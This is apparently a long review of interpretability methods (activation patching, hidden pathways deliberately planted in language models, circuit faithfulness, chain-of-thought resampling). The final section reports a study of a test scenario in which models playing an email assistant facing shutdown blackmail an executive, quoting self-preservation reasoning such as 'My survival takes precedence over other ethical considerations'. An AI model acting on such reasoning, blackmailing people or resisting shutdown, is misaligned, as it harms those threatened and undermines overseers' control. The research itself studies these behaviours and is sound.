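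Rewriting training examples is more useful for finding a way to fix a behavior than for identifying which examples caused it. Most of the preference pairs' effect on sycophancy came from a part of the dataset in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every preferred response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, every rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones, produced a rate of 0.6%. Before preference training, the rate for the model being trained was 12%, so the swapped pairs made it less sycophantic than it had been at the start.

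Blank and colleagues also kept the instructions and regenerated the responses with other pairs of models, which is closer to a matched contrast. Across 15 pairs, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. This result is better evidence about the cause than the label swap, because it links the size of the effect to the suspected property. However, larger and more capable models tend to be more sycophantic, so the pairs also differed in quality.

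## Do unnatural internal states invalidate an intervention?

When an experimenter copies an activation from one prompt into a run on another, the network may enter a state that no prompt would produce. Some researchers hold that results from such a state don't describe how the network actually operates. This is the same objection raised against unrealistic inputs, such as black photographs and impossible loan applicants, applied to the network's internal states.

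Others reply that experiments often create conditions that never occur naturally. A geneticist can learn what a gene does by disabling it in a mouse, even if that mouse might not survive in the wild. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes a broadly similar view, in which explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The alternative doesn't have to be common. People on this side of the debate accept an intervention that produces a state that never occurs in the model otherwise, provided that it leaves the computation under study intact.

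### Why patching produces unnatural states

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proved that unnatural states are almost unavoidable when an experimenter patches part of an activation. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations on one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both lie on the edge. Taking the first neuron's value from $(1, 0)$ and the second's from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the disc.

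The general result concerns the set $\mathcal M$ of natural activations. Let $I_i$ be the set of values that neuron $i$ takes on natural inputs. If every possible patch between members of $\mathcal M$ stays inside $\mathcal M$, then

$$\mathcal M = I_1 \times I_2 \times \cdots \times I_d,$$

so every combination of the neurons' values must occur naturally. To see why, pick any such combination. For each neuron, some natural activation has the chosen value. Start with the activation that has the right value for neuron 1, patch in the right value for neuron 2, then for neuron 3, and so on. Each patch stays inside $\mathcal M$ by assumption, and the last one produces the chosen combination. If $\mathcal M$ is also convex, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Real neurons are correlated, so their activations don't fill a box.

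The proof shows that some patch will leave the natural set if an experimenter tries them all, but it doesn't show whether a typical patch will, or how far outside the set it would land. Grant and colleagues therefore measured three common kinds of intervention in language models. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution by more than sampling variation alone would explain.

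Copying a component's entire activation can still produce an unnatural combination, because the rest of the network runs on the original prompt. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived a measure of how much the combination matters. Let $Y(m, r)$ be the output when the component's activation comes from prompt $m$ and the rest of the network runs on prompt $r$, and write $c$ for the clean prompt and $k$ for the corrupted one. The *interaction* is

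$$\mathrm{INT} = \big[Y(c,c) - Y(k,c)\big] - \big[Y(c,k) - Y(k,k)\big].$$

The first bracket is the component's effect in a clean run and the second is its effect in a corrupted run. For smooth networks, they proved that

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,K,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $K$ is the greatest curvature of the later layers in the region between the four runs. If the later layers are linear there, the interaction is zero however far the patch moves the activation.

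Closely matched prompts keep both changes small. In GPT-2 small, rankings of attention heads from clean and corrupted runs correlated at 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only at 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15 when the corrupted prompt used unrelated names. But a large interaction doesn't prove there is an artefact, because a component that normally works only in combination with others will also produce a large interaction.

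### Harmless and harmful departures

Some unnatural states make no difference to the computation. If the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons, raising one by 100 and lowering the other by 100 leaves that sum unchanged. In general, a change $v$ to the activation $h$ has no effect on a layer with weights $W$ if $Wv = 0$, because $W(h + v) = Wh$. Similarly, if later nonlinear layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 2 to 7 has no effect, even if 7 never naturally occurs with the rest of the activation.

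Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless to claims about what the later layers do as a whole. They also point out that an experimenter may want to cause such a departure, because changing the activation along a direction is the direct way to check that later layers ignore that direction.

Other departures switch on a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs but affects the output during an intervention. In the paper's worked example, a small network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. The experimenter subtracts the average activation for class B from the average for class A, then adds the result to each B activation to try to make the network classify it as A.

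| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B, case 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B, case 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed. In case 2 the edit works through unit 1, which natural A inputs also use. In case 1 it works entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Spoofing tends to be noticeable because it damages the model's performance, but in case 1 the hidden pathway produces the answer the experimenter predicted.

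As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited activation to the nearest point between natural A activations. The effect disappears, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural state caused it. The check is less decisive than it looks because, in this example, it also eliminates the success in case 2, which used an ordinary unit. It moves both edited activations to the midpoint of the two natural A activations, where the score is zero.

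A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extension of the example, a signal from elsewhere in the network can push the prediction to a third class, C. On natural activations, the signal must exceed at least 1.25 to do this. After the case 1 edit, 0.75 is enough, because unit 3 also contributes to C. An experimenter who tests the edit only in contexts with a weak signal will see the expected answer every time. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and note that nobody can test every context.

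Whether unnatural internal states are a problem depends on the claim. An engineer who wants to control a model's answers may not care which units produce them, but a researcher who claims that the model uses a certain direction to tell A from B needs to know that the intervention worked through units the model normally uses.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Interventions optimised by an algorithm are especially likely to raise this problem. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of neurons) that represents some variable. It uses gradient descent to find the direction along which patching from one prompt to another best produces the output that changing the variable should cause. The search optimises only for that output, regardless of how the network produces it.

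Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the search can go wrong, using a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. The hidden activations are $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries $x$ to the output. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the hidden activations to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output to 5, the same output that patching the third unit would give. The patch does this by moving information from the disconnected unit into the dormant one.

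Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer cut the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the whole layer slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that the next weights ignore, the cut shrank to 13.5%. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this test also rejects good directions. In the toy network, removing the ignored part of the third unit's direction leaves only 20% of its effect, so the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. They also pointed out that the patch behind the 46.7% cut changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They see the supposed illusions as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. Makelov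 and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in the toy network are artificial, since rotating its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that produces the output, but they argued that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix different components. Neither side could settle how often hidden pathways matter in practice, because nobody knew which of a real model's successes used them.

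### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, supplied the missing answer key by building hidden pathways into four pretrained language models: GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \max\left(0,\; u^\top x - b\right),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later layer and $u$ is a chosen direction. The threshold $b$ lies slightly above the highest value that $u^\top x$ reaches on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts and the model's answers stay the same, but an intervention that pushes $x$ past the threshold switches it on.

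Liu and Chen had models choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". An intervention succeeded if it made the model give the answer to the other prompt in a pair. Liu and Chen then repeated the intervention with the planted units switched off. If a successful intervention no longer produced that answer, it had succeeded by the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions, including those on unmodified models.

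The pathways had four designs. In the first, the pathway consisted of new units that wrote directly to the output. The second pushed one existing neuron outside its usual range, and the third did the same to 64 neurons. The fourth, which was the hardest to detect, acted on 128 neurons but kept each within its usual range, so only the combination of values was unnatural.

An obvious way to find wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen compared this with a test of what happens downstream. They reran each intervention while limiting every neuron they monitored in later layers to the range it takes on natural prompts with the same answer. If $\mathrm{LD}$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $\mathrm{LD}_\Pi$ is the difference with these limits in place, the *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* is

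$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_\Pi)\big)}{\text{median natural } |\mathrm{LD}|}.$$

Suppose the model normally prefers one pronoun by 4 points. An intervention makes it prefer "she" by 3 points, but with the limits in place it prefers "he" by 1. The limits have therefore shifted the preference by 4 points, and dividing this by the normal preference of 4 gives a score of 1. A harmless departure from normal internal states, one that doesn't affect later layers, scores zero.

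The table gives AUROCs for how well each measure separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. Each range covers the averages for the four models. "Visible" pathways push single units outside their usual range, and "in-range" pathways do not.

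| Measure | Pronouns, visible | Pronouns, in-range | Verbs, visible | Verbs, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limits on each later neuron | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Limits on combinations as well | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour distance was worse than guessing for every model and every design. Wrong-mechanism successes were *closer* to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Reversing the measure would not make it reliable, because it was close to chance on the verb task in the Pythia models.

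The benchmark's design probably contributes to this result, because the thresholds sat only 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations beyond the natural maximum and the units had strong effects once active. Pathways that activate only further from the natural range might be easier to detect by distance. The result still refutes the general assumption that an activation close to natural ones must work through the normal mechanism.

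The high scores in the second row should also be discounted somewhat, because limiting a new unit to its natural range sets it to zero, which is almost the same operation that defined the right answer. Liu and Chen therefore treat the visible designs as a sanity check and the in-range design as the real test. Limits on single neurons mostly failed that test, except on the verb task in GPT-2. Limits on combinations did better, but for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, none of Liu and Chen's measures was reliably better than chance.

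Researchers already rely on checks at the site of the intervention. *reward-lens* flags a patch as harmful if the activation is more than two standard deviations from normal, measured by Mahalanobis distance, and the patch produces at least a tenth of the effect under study. The second condition rules out few successful interventions, since a patch that reverses an answer always has a large effect. In Liu and Chen's tests, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

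*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) makes a more careful comparison, between interventions at two adjacent token positions that moved the activations about equally far from normal. Interventions at the first position changed the confidence that the model Gemma 3 expressed, while those at the second did not have the same effect. This is good evidence that general disruption doesn't explain the change, but it doesn't exclude a hidden pathway that only the first position can trigger.

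### Searches that find the shortcut

DAS was very good at finding the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with visible pathways, the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81–100% of its successes. This share depended on the strength of the model's own signal. On the verb task, where that signal is strong, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, though it reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

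They then prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which activations varied most. On the pronoun task, DAS still succeeded on 8–26% of examples, mostly through planted pathways. A researcher who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the model stores gender in a second location.

In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalized the search when it produced unusual activity in later layers. The share of pronoun successes that depended mainly on visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. In the restricted search, at least 92% of the remaining successes still came from those pathways despite the penalty. Discouraging shortcuts makes them rarer, but it doesn't make the remaining successes trustworthy if the search can't reach the real mechanism.

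Grant and colleagues tried a penalty at the patched site that pulls the patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate. In a synthetic task, directions found with the penalty also worked better on classes not used in the search. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller departures from natural activations make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

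In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer a more general tool, a diffusion model trained on one billion activations from a language model. To repair an edited activation, they add noise to it and then remove the noise with the diffusion model, which moves the activation back towards the natural distribution while keeping most of the edit. When they used this repair while steering a model towards a topic or persona, the model's text was more fluent for the same strength of effect. Fluency is a good test for steering, where the aim is to control the output. But Liu and Chen's results suggest that a natural-looking activation at one site is not enough to support claims about mechanisms.

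### How often does this happen in ordinary models?

Liu and Chen also ran the downstream test on the four models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if limiting the later neurons removed more than a typical natural margin. For ordinary patching, mean-difference edits and standard DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B.

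In Pythia-6.9B, too, Liu and Chen found no suspicious successes when they excluded the DAS direction and between 1 and 32 others from the search. Excluding only one other direction gave 2,232 successes, none of them suspicious. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a genuine signal can extend over many directions, so a search can find it even without the main ones.

The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the verb task were suspicious when the search excluded one other direction (49 of 154) or four (47 of 155). With 32 excluded, 2 of 55 were suspicious. All the suspicious cases came from interventions at the final token and involved normally active neurons that had gone outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because the mechanism can't be confirmed without planted pathways. Later layers may also compensate when the test limits a neuron,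 which can distort the score.

The low figures elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the visible designs but at most 2.6% for the in-range design. The criterion also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention. A researcher who patches whole activations between matched prompts therefore has some evidence that single neurons are behaving normally, but almost no evidence about whether they are combined in unusual ways.

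### Insertion and deletion scores

Unnatural inputs cause similar problems when researchers use them to evaluate feature attributions. The *deletion* score replaces an image's pixels, starting with those ranked most important by the attribution, and tracks the model's output for the original class. A steep fall counts in the attribution's favour. The *insertion* score starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a steep rise is good. Both scores need a reference input to supply the replacement values.

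Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier, using 11 references that included zeros, averages, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the reference. A linear model is enough to show why. Let the output be

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

Replacing pixel $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best order ranks pixels by this product, which integrated gradients with a zero baseline calculates. Adding random noise $\xi$ to the pixel instead changes the output by $w_i \xi$, which doesn't depend on the pixel's original value. Only the weights matter in this case, and the plain gradient measures them.

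With $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the input $(1, 5)$, setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 5. Noise of equal size has three times as much effect through $x_1$ as through $x_2$. The two references rank the pixels in opposite order, even though the model is linear and both calculations are correct. A benchmark that uses one of them therefore favours methods that share its reference, as in the tests of expected gradients.

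Insertion rankings were much more stable, but for a bad reason. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the ordinary range, measured by how far the classifier's activations on them were from its nearest activations on real images. Insertion starts from a wholly artificial image, so the method that restores something recognisable soonest scores best, and this depends less on the reference. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and most of its score came before the image had become very unusual.

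Picard and colleagues wanted a reference that removes information without making the image unnatural, and found that existing references achieved one aim at the expense of the other. Filling the gap with realistic content doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the experimenter deletes the snow, an image generator will use the rest of the picture to fill the gap with snow again.

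They instead searched for an image that produces zeros in the classifier's penultimate layer and has a mix of coarse and fine detail similar to that of real photographs. The resulting image differed greatly between classifiers, and it balanced the two aims better than the other references did. But an all-zero activation is not necessarily ordinary. The evidence that these images stay close to ordinary data also comes from nearest-neighbour distance, and Liu and Chen's results show that a network's activations can be close to natural ones by that measure while the network still reaches its answer in an abnormal way.

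## When changing the reference changes the finding: circuits and reasoning traces

Researchers can test how much a result depends on its reference by repeating the experiment with a different one. Two recent studies did this for circuits, the small parts of a network said to produce a behaviour. Circuits built from whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks served many tasks at once, and this large effect held whichever replacement values the experimenters used. A slight specialisation of circuits for common or rare words was clear with one kind of replacement but doubtful with two others. In the written reasoning of language models, a stricter reference changed which steps appeared to lead a model to blackmail.

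### Six choices behind one score

A circuit's *faithfulness* is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when the experimenter ablates the rest of the model. In 2024, Miller and colleagues listed six choices an experimenter makes when measuring faithfulness.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Attention heads and feed-forward blocks, single neurons, or learned features |
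| What to replace | A component's whole output, one connection between two components, or a whole path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, noise, or a value from another prompt |
| Word positions | All of them, or only those that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit itself, or everything outside it |

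Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six methodological choices. The original study of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small replaced whole components with average activations at specified word positions, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Replacing activations at every word position lowered the score, as did taking the replacement values from single prompts instead of averages. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit.

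The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging first and then dividing gives 85%. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives 288%, because the second prompt alone scores 500%. The original study averaged first, which gave the lower figure. Scores also varied greatly between prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model on average while behaving very differently on many prompts.

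The 87% score therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit. Some of the six choices follow from the claim being tested. The discoverers had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the test that replaced connections at those positions best represented their hypothesis. That test gave a score above 100%. Miller and colleagues saw no single right choice of replacement value, because that choice partly defines the task.

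### Circuits for common and rare words

If a search finds different circuits for common and rare words, the model may process the two differently, or the search may have picked different parts of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tried to distinguish these explanations with a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran the search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

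The search method, ACDC, replaces the signal on one connection at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt, and discards the connection if the model's prediction hardly changes. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. To test whether this gap reflected different computations, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If those extra connections were specialised, they should have raised accuracy mainly on their own band.

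The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on the connections' own band and on the other bands.

| Model | Resample: own / other | Mean: own / other | Zero: own / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 / 9.9 | 11.5 / 9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 / 28.2 | 40.1 / 38.6 | 12.7 / 12.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 / 43.4 | 36.1 / 29.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 / 48.5 | 42.7 / 35.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
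| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 / 73.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 |

With resampled values, the connections helped their own band by about two points more than the others, and the difference was statistically significant in every model (p ≤ 0.028). With average values, the difference was not significant in any model (p = 0.09 to 0.21), and with zeros it nearly disappeared. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling probably created the advantage.

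The evidence for this is weaker than the p-values suggest. In the three largest models, the advantage was 5 to 7 points with averages, larger than with resampled values, but it was not statistically significant. With a band of very rare words added, the advantage with averages was positive in all three repetitions for every model. Zero ablation reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to less than 1%, which left almost nothing to compare, and in the smallest model the extra connections made accuracy worse. Only Pythia-160M gives a fair test with zeros, and there the advantage did disappear.

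The broader conclusion that any specialisation by word frequency is slight holds up better, though it is uncertain whether such specialisation exists at all. Connections found for one band helped the other bands 81–97% as much as those bands' own connections with resampled values, and 66–96% as much with averages. To test whether the method could detect real specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules. They confirmed in six of them that the rules relied on different components, and the method detected the difference.

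Another of the six choices, whether to test individual connections or whole components, had a far larger effect in this study than the replacement value had on the own-band advantage. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections shared by all five conditions gave an accuracy of only 12% alone. When the experimenters also kept every other outgoing connection from the same components, accuracy rose to 97%. Someone who tested only whole components would have concluded that the shared core was almost a complete explanation.

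### Circuits that serve every task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic, indirect objects and science exam questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, the researchers selected the 10% of the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit contained the components selected in at least half of its examples. They measured how much accuracy on each task fell when they ablated its own circuit, and compared this with the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

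Zero-ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zero-ablating other tasks' circuits. With a second method of estimating effects, the difference was 5.4 points. When average activations replaced the zeros, the differences were 1.6 and 6.9 points. Across all pairs of tasks, the damage under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97.

The result probably held because circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks. Disrupting such a block harms every task that depends on it, almost regardless of what replaces its activations. Still, replacing activations with averages showed that the shared blocks must carry something that varies from prompt to prompt, which zero ablation could not have shown. The averages came from corrupted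 prompts for the task under test, so they preserved any signal that was constant across those prompts. The study did not try replacing each activation with its value from a matched prompt, which might separate a block's contributions to different tasks more finely.

This matters for safety edits aimed at one behaviour. Suppose a developer finds a circuit for writing malicious code and disables its attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The model stops writing malicious code, but it may also have lost much of its ability to do arithmetic or answer science questions. To show that the edit is targeted, the developer has to measure unrelated abilities and check that disabling an unrelated task's circuit does not stop the behaviour just as well.

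Circuits built from smaller units are more specific to a task but vary more from example to example. With circuits built from single neurons, ablating a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than ablating the others, and specificity followed a similar pattern with average activations. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of the neurons selected for any one example, compared with 78–89% for heads and blocks. An edit to those recurring neurons might miss much of what the model uses on a particular prompt.

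None of the six tasks was a safety behaviour or required a long answer. Whole components can also be fairly specific to a task. Ablating the components found in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The researchers add that their results apply less directly to edits that change one direction in the activations, since such an edit can leave the rest of a component's output unchanged.

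The method of estimating effects mattered more than the choice between zeros and averages as the reference. Circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, on a scale where identical circuits score 1, while circuits that one method found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### Decisive under patching, dispensable under ablation

Patching and ablation can disagree about the same component even in a network with no hidden pathways or backup components. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved this for a simplified model in which each part adds its own contribution to a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. In slightly simplified notation, the score on prompt $x$ is

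$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i c_i(x),$$

where $c_i(x)$ is the contribution of part $i$ and $s_0(x)$ is everything else. Patching part $i$ from prompt A into prompt B changes the score on B by

$$c_i(A) - c_i(B),$$

while ablating it changes the score by

$$-c_i(B).$$

Patching measures how much a part's contribution differs between two prompts, and ablation measures how large that contribution is on one of them. A part can score high on either measure and low on the other.

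Khemais constructed a case in which patching any single part reverses the answer but ablating it does not. The numbers below are for two parts.

| Run | Part 1 | Part 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Prompt B, part 1 patched from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt B, part 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Part 1 will look decisive to an experimenter who only patches and dispensable to one who only ablates. The reverse can also happen. If a part contributes −2 on both prompts and the score on B is −1, patching the part changes nothing, but ablating it raises the score to 1 and reverses the answer. In the indirect-object task, a component that signals that a name comes next behaves this way.

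Both operations set the contribution to a reference value $r$, which changes the score by $r - c_i(B)$, so the formulas differ only in their choice of $r$.

When ablating a part does little harm but patching it has a large effect, the mismatch is not enough to show that another component has taken over as a backup. In the table, the two experiments disagree even though part 2 contributes −0.5 whether or not part 1 is present.

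In real networks, contributions do not simply add up, because a feed-forward block takes the output of the attention heads before it as input. Khemais derived a formula for the resulting error and measured it in small transformers trained on an artificial task. Across 39 ablations, the simple model's predictions tended to be worse where this interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 ablations suggested a clear threshold below which the simple model was reliable, but the other 25 did not confirm it.

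### Do circuits reproduce a model's mistakes?

People who audit a model often want to explain a failure, so a circuit that reproduces only the model's successes is of limited use to them. Zhang and colleagues found that the manual indirect-object circuit missed most of GPT-2 small's errors, and they also tested circuits from three automatic methods. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with averages, all of these circuits agreed with the model on at least 97% of the sentences it got right. The table shows the share of the model's errors that the circuits reproduced.

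| Search method | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 11.8% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
| EAP-IG | 41.7% | 51.4% | 44.0% |
| Edge Pruning | 11.4% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

The finding that the circuits reproduce correct answers far more often than errors held under every kind of ablation. Resampling appears to help the circuits reproduce errors, but replacement values that add noise can raise the error score without making a circuit a better explanation. The task offers only two names, so a circuit that chose between them at random would reproduce half of the errors and only half of the correct answers. The manual circuit fits this pattern because its error score improved under resampling while its agreement on correct answers fell from 99.5% to 91.2%.

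On the task of completing Python documentation, the reference did affect whether the same EAP-IG circuit reproduced correct answers more often than errors. With average activations, it reproduced 65.6% of correct answers and 69.4% of errors, and with resampled activations it reproduced both equally often. With optimal constants, it reproduced 89.9% of correct answers and 60.0% of errors.

Zhang and colleagues restored omitted attention heads to the manual indirect-object circuit, which improved its agreement with the full model on errors under both kinds of replacement they tried. With resampled values, agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on correct answers. To find what the added heads contributed, they took a sentence containing "gave a bone to" and replaced the information these heads read from "bone" with its value from a version containing "snack". Replacements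 of this kind corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object being given had influenced which name the model chose, and the original circuit left out this influence.

### Resampling a chain of thought

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act. To test whether a sentence in it mattered, a researcher must choose a replacement, as in activation patching. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) let the model write the replacement.

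They used a test scenario that Anthropic had published, in which the model plays an email assistant called Alex. The emails reveal that the company will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open models and tested each sentence in three steps:

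1. Cut the chain of thought just before the sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Keep the continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
3. Compare the model's final actions in those continuations with its actions when the original sentence stays in place.

They sorted the actions into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The importance of sentence $S_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of actions:

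$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{action} \mid S_i \text{ replaced})\;\|\;p(\text{action} \mid S_i \text{ kept})\,\big].$$

The reference is therefore a sample of what the model would normally have written at that point. By this measure, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important, including those about planning, leverage over Kyle and the model's own survival.

One reason is that a model often returns to an idea after an experimenter removes it. Suppose blackmail follows in 60% of runs that contain a certain plan and in 10% of runs that never mention it. If the model comes up with the plan again in four out of five continuations, the blackmail rate after resampling is

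$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 50\%.$$

The measured effect is a drop of 10 points, although the plan makes a difference of 50.

Macar and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter reference, in which the removed idea never reappears. They search each continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the removed one. If it is too similar, they cut the text there and resample again, and they compare actions only in runs that end up without the idea. The number of rounds needed to eliminate an idea also shows how persistent it is. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the least persistent and disappeared after about one to four rounds.

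With this reference, planning sentences stood out as important, while self-preservation sentences had a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the model had only two possible actions and chose blackmail half the time, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a change of about three percentage points in that rate. Macar and colleagues suggest that statements about survival mostly rationalise a decision that the model reaches by noticing its leverage and making a plan.

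The low score for self-preservation is more informative than the high score for planning. In runs where no plan to threaten Kyle ever appears, the model has likely chosen to do something else. By keeping only those runs, the stricter method partly selects for the absence of blackmail, which would make planning look important even if writing the plan down had no effect of its own. This selection is much weaker for self-preservation, because a model can easily threaten Kyle without mentioning its survival.

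### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues also tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Some were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from the same model's reasoning in another run. These insertions had effects close to zero. For comparison, the researchers sampled possible next sentences from the model at the insertion point and inserted one with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail.

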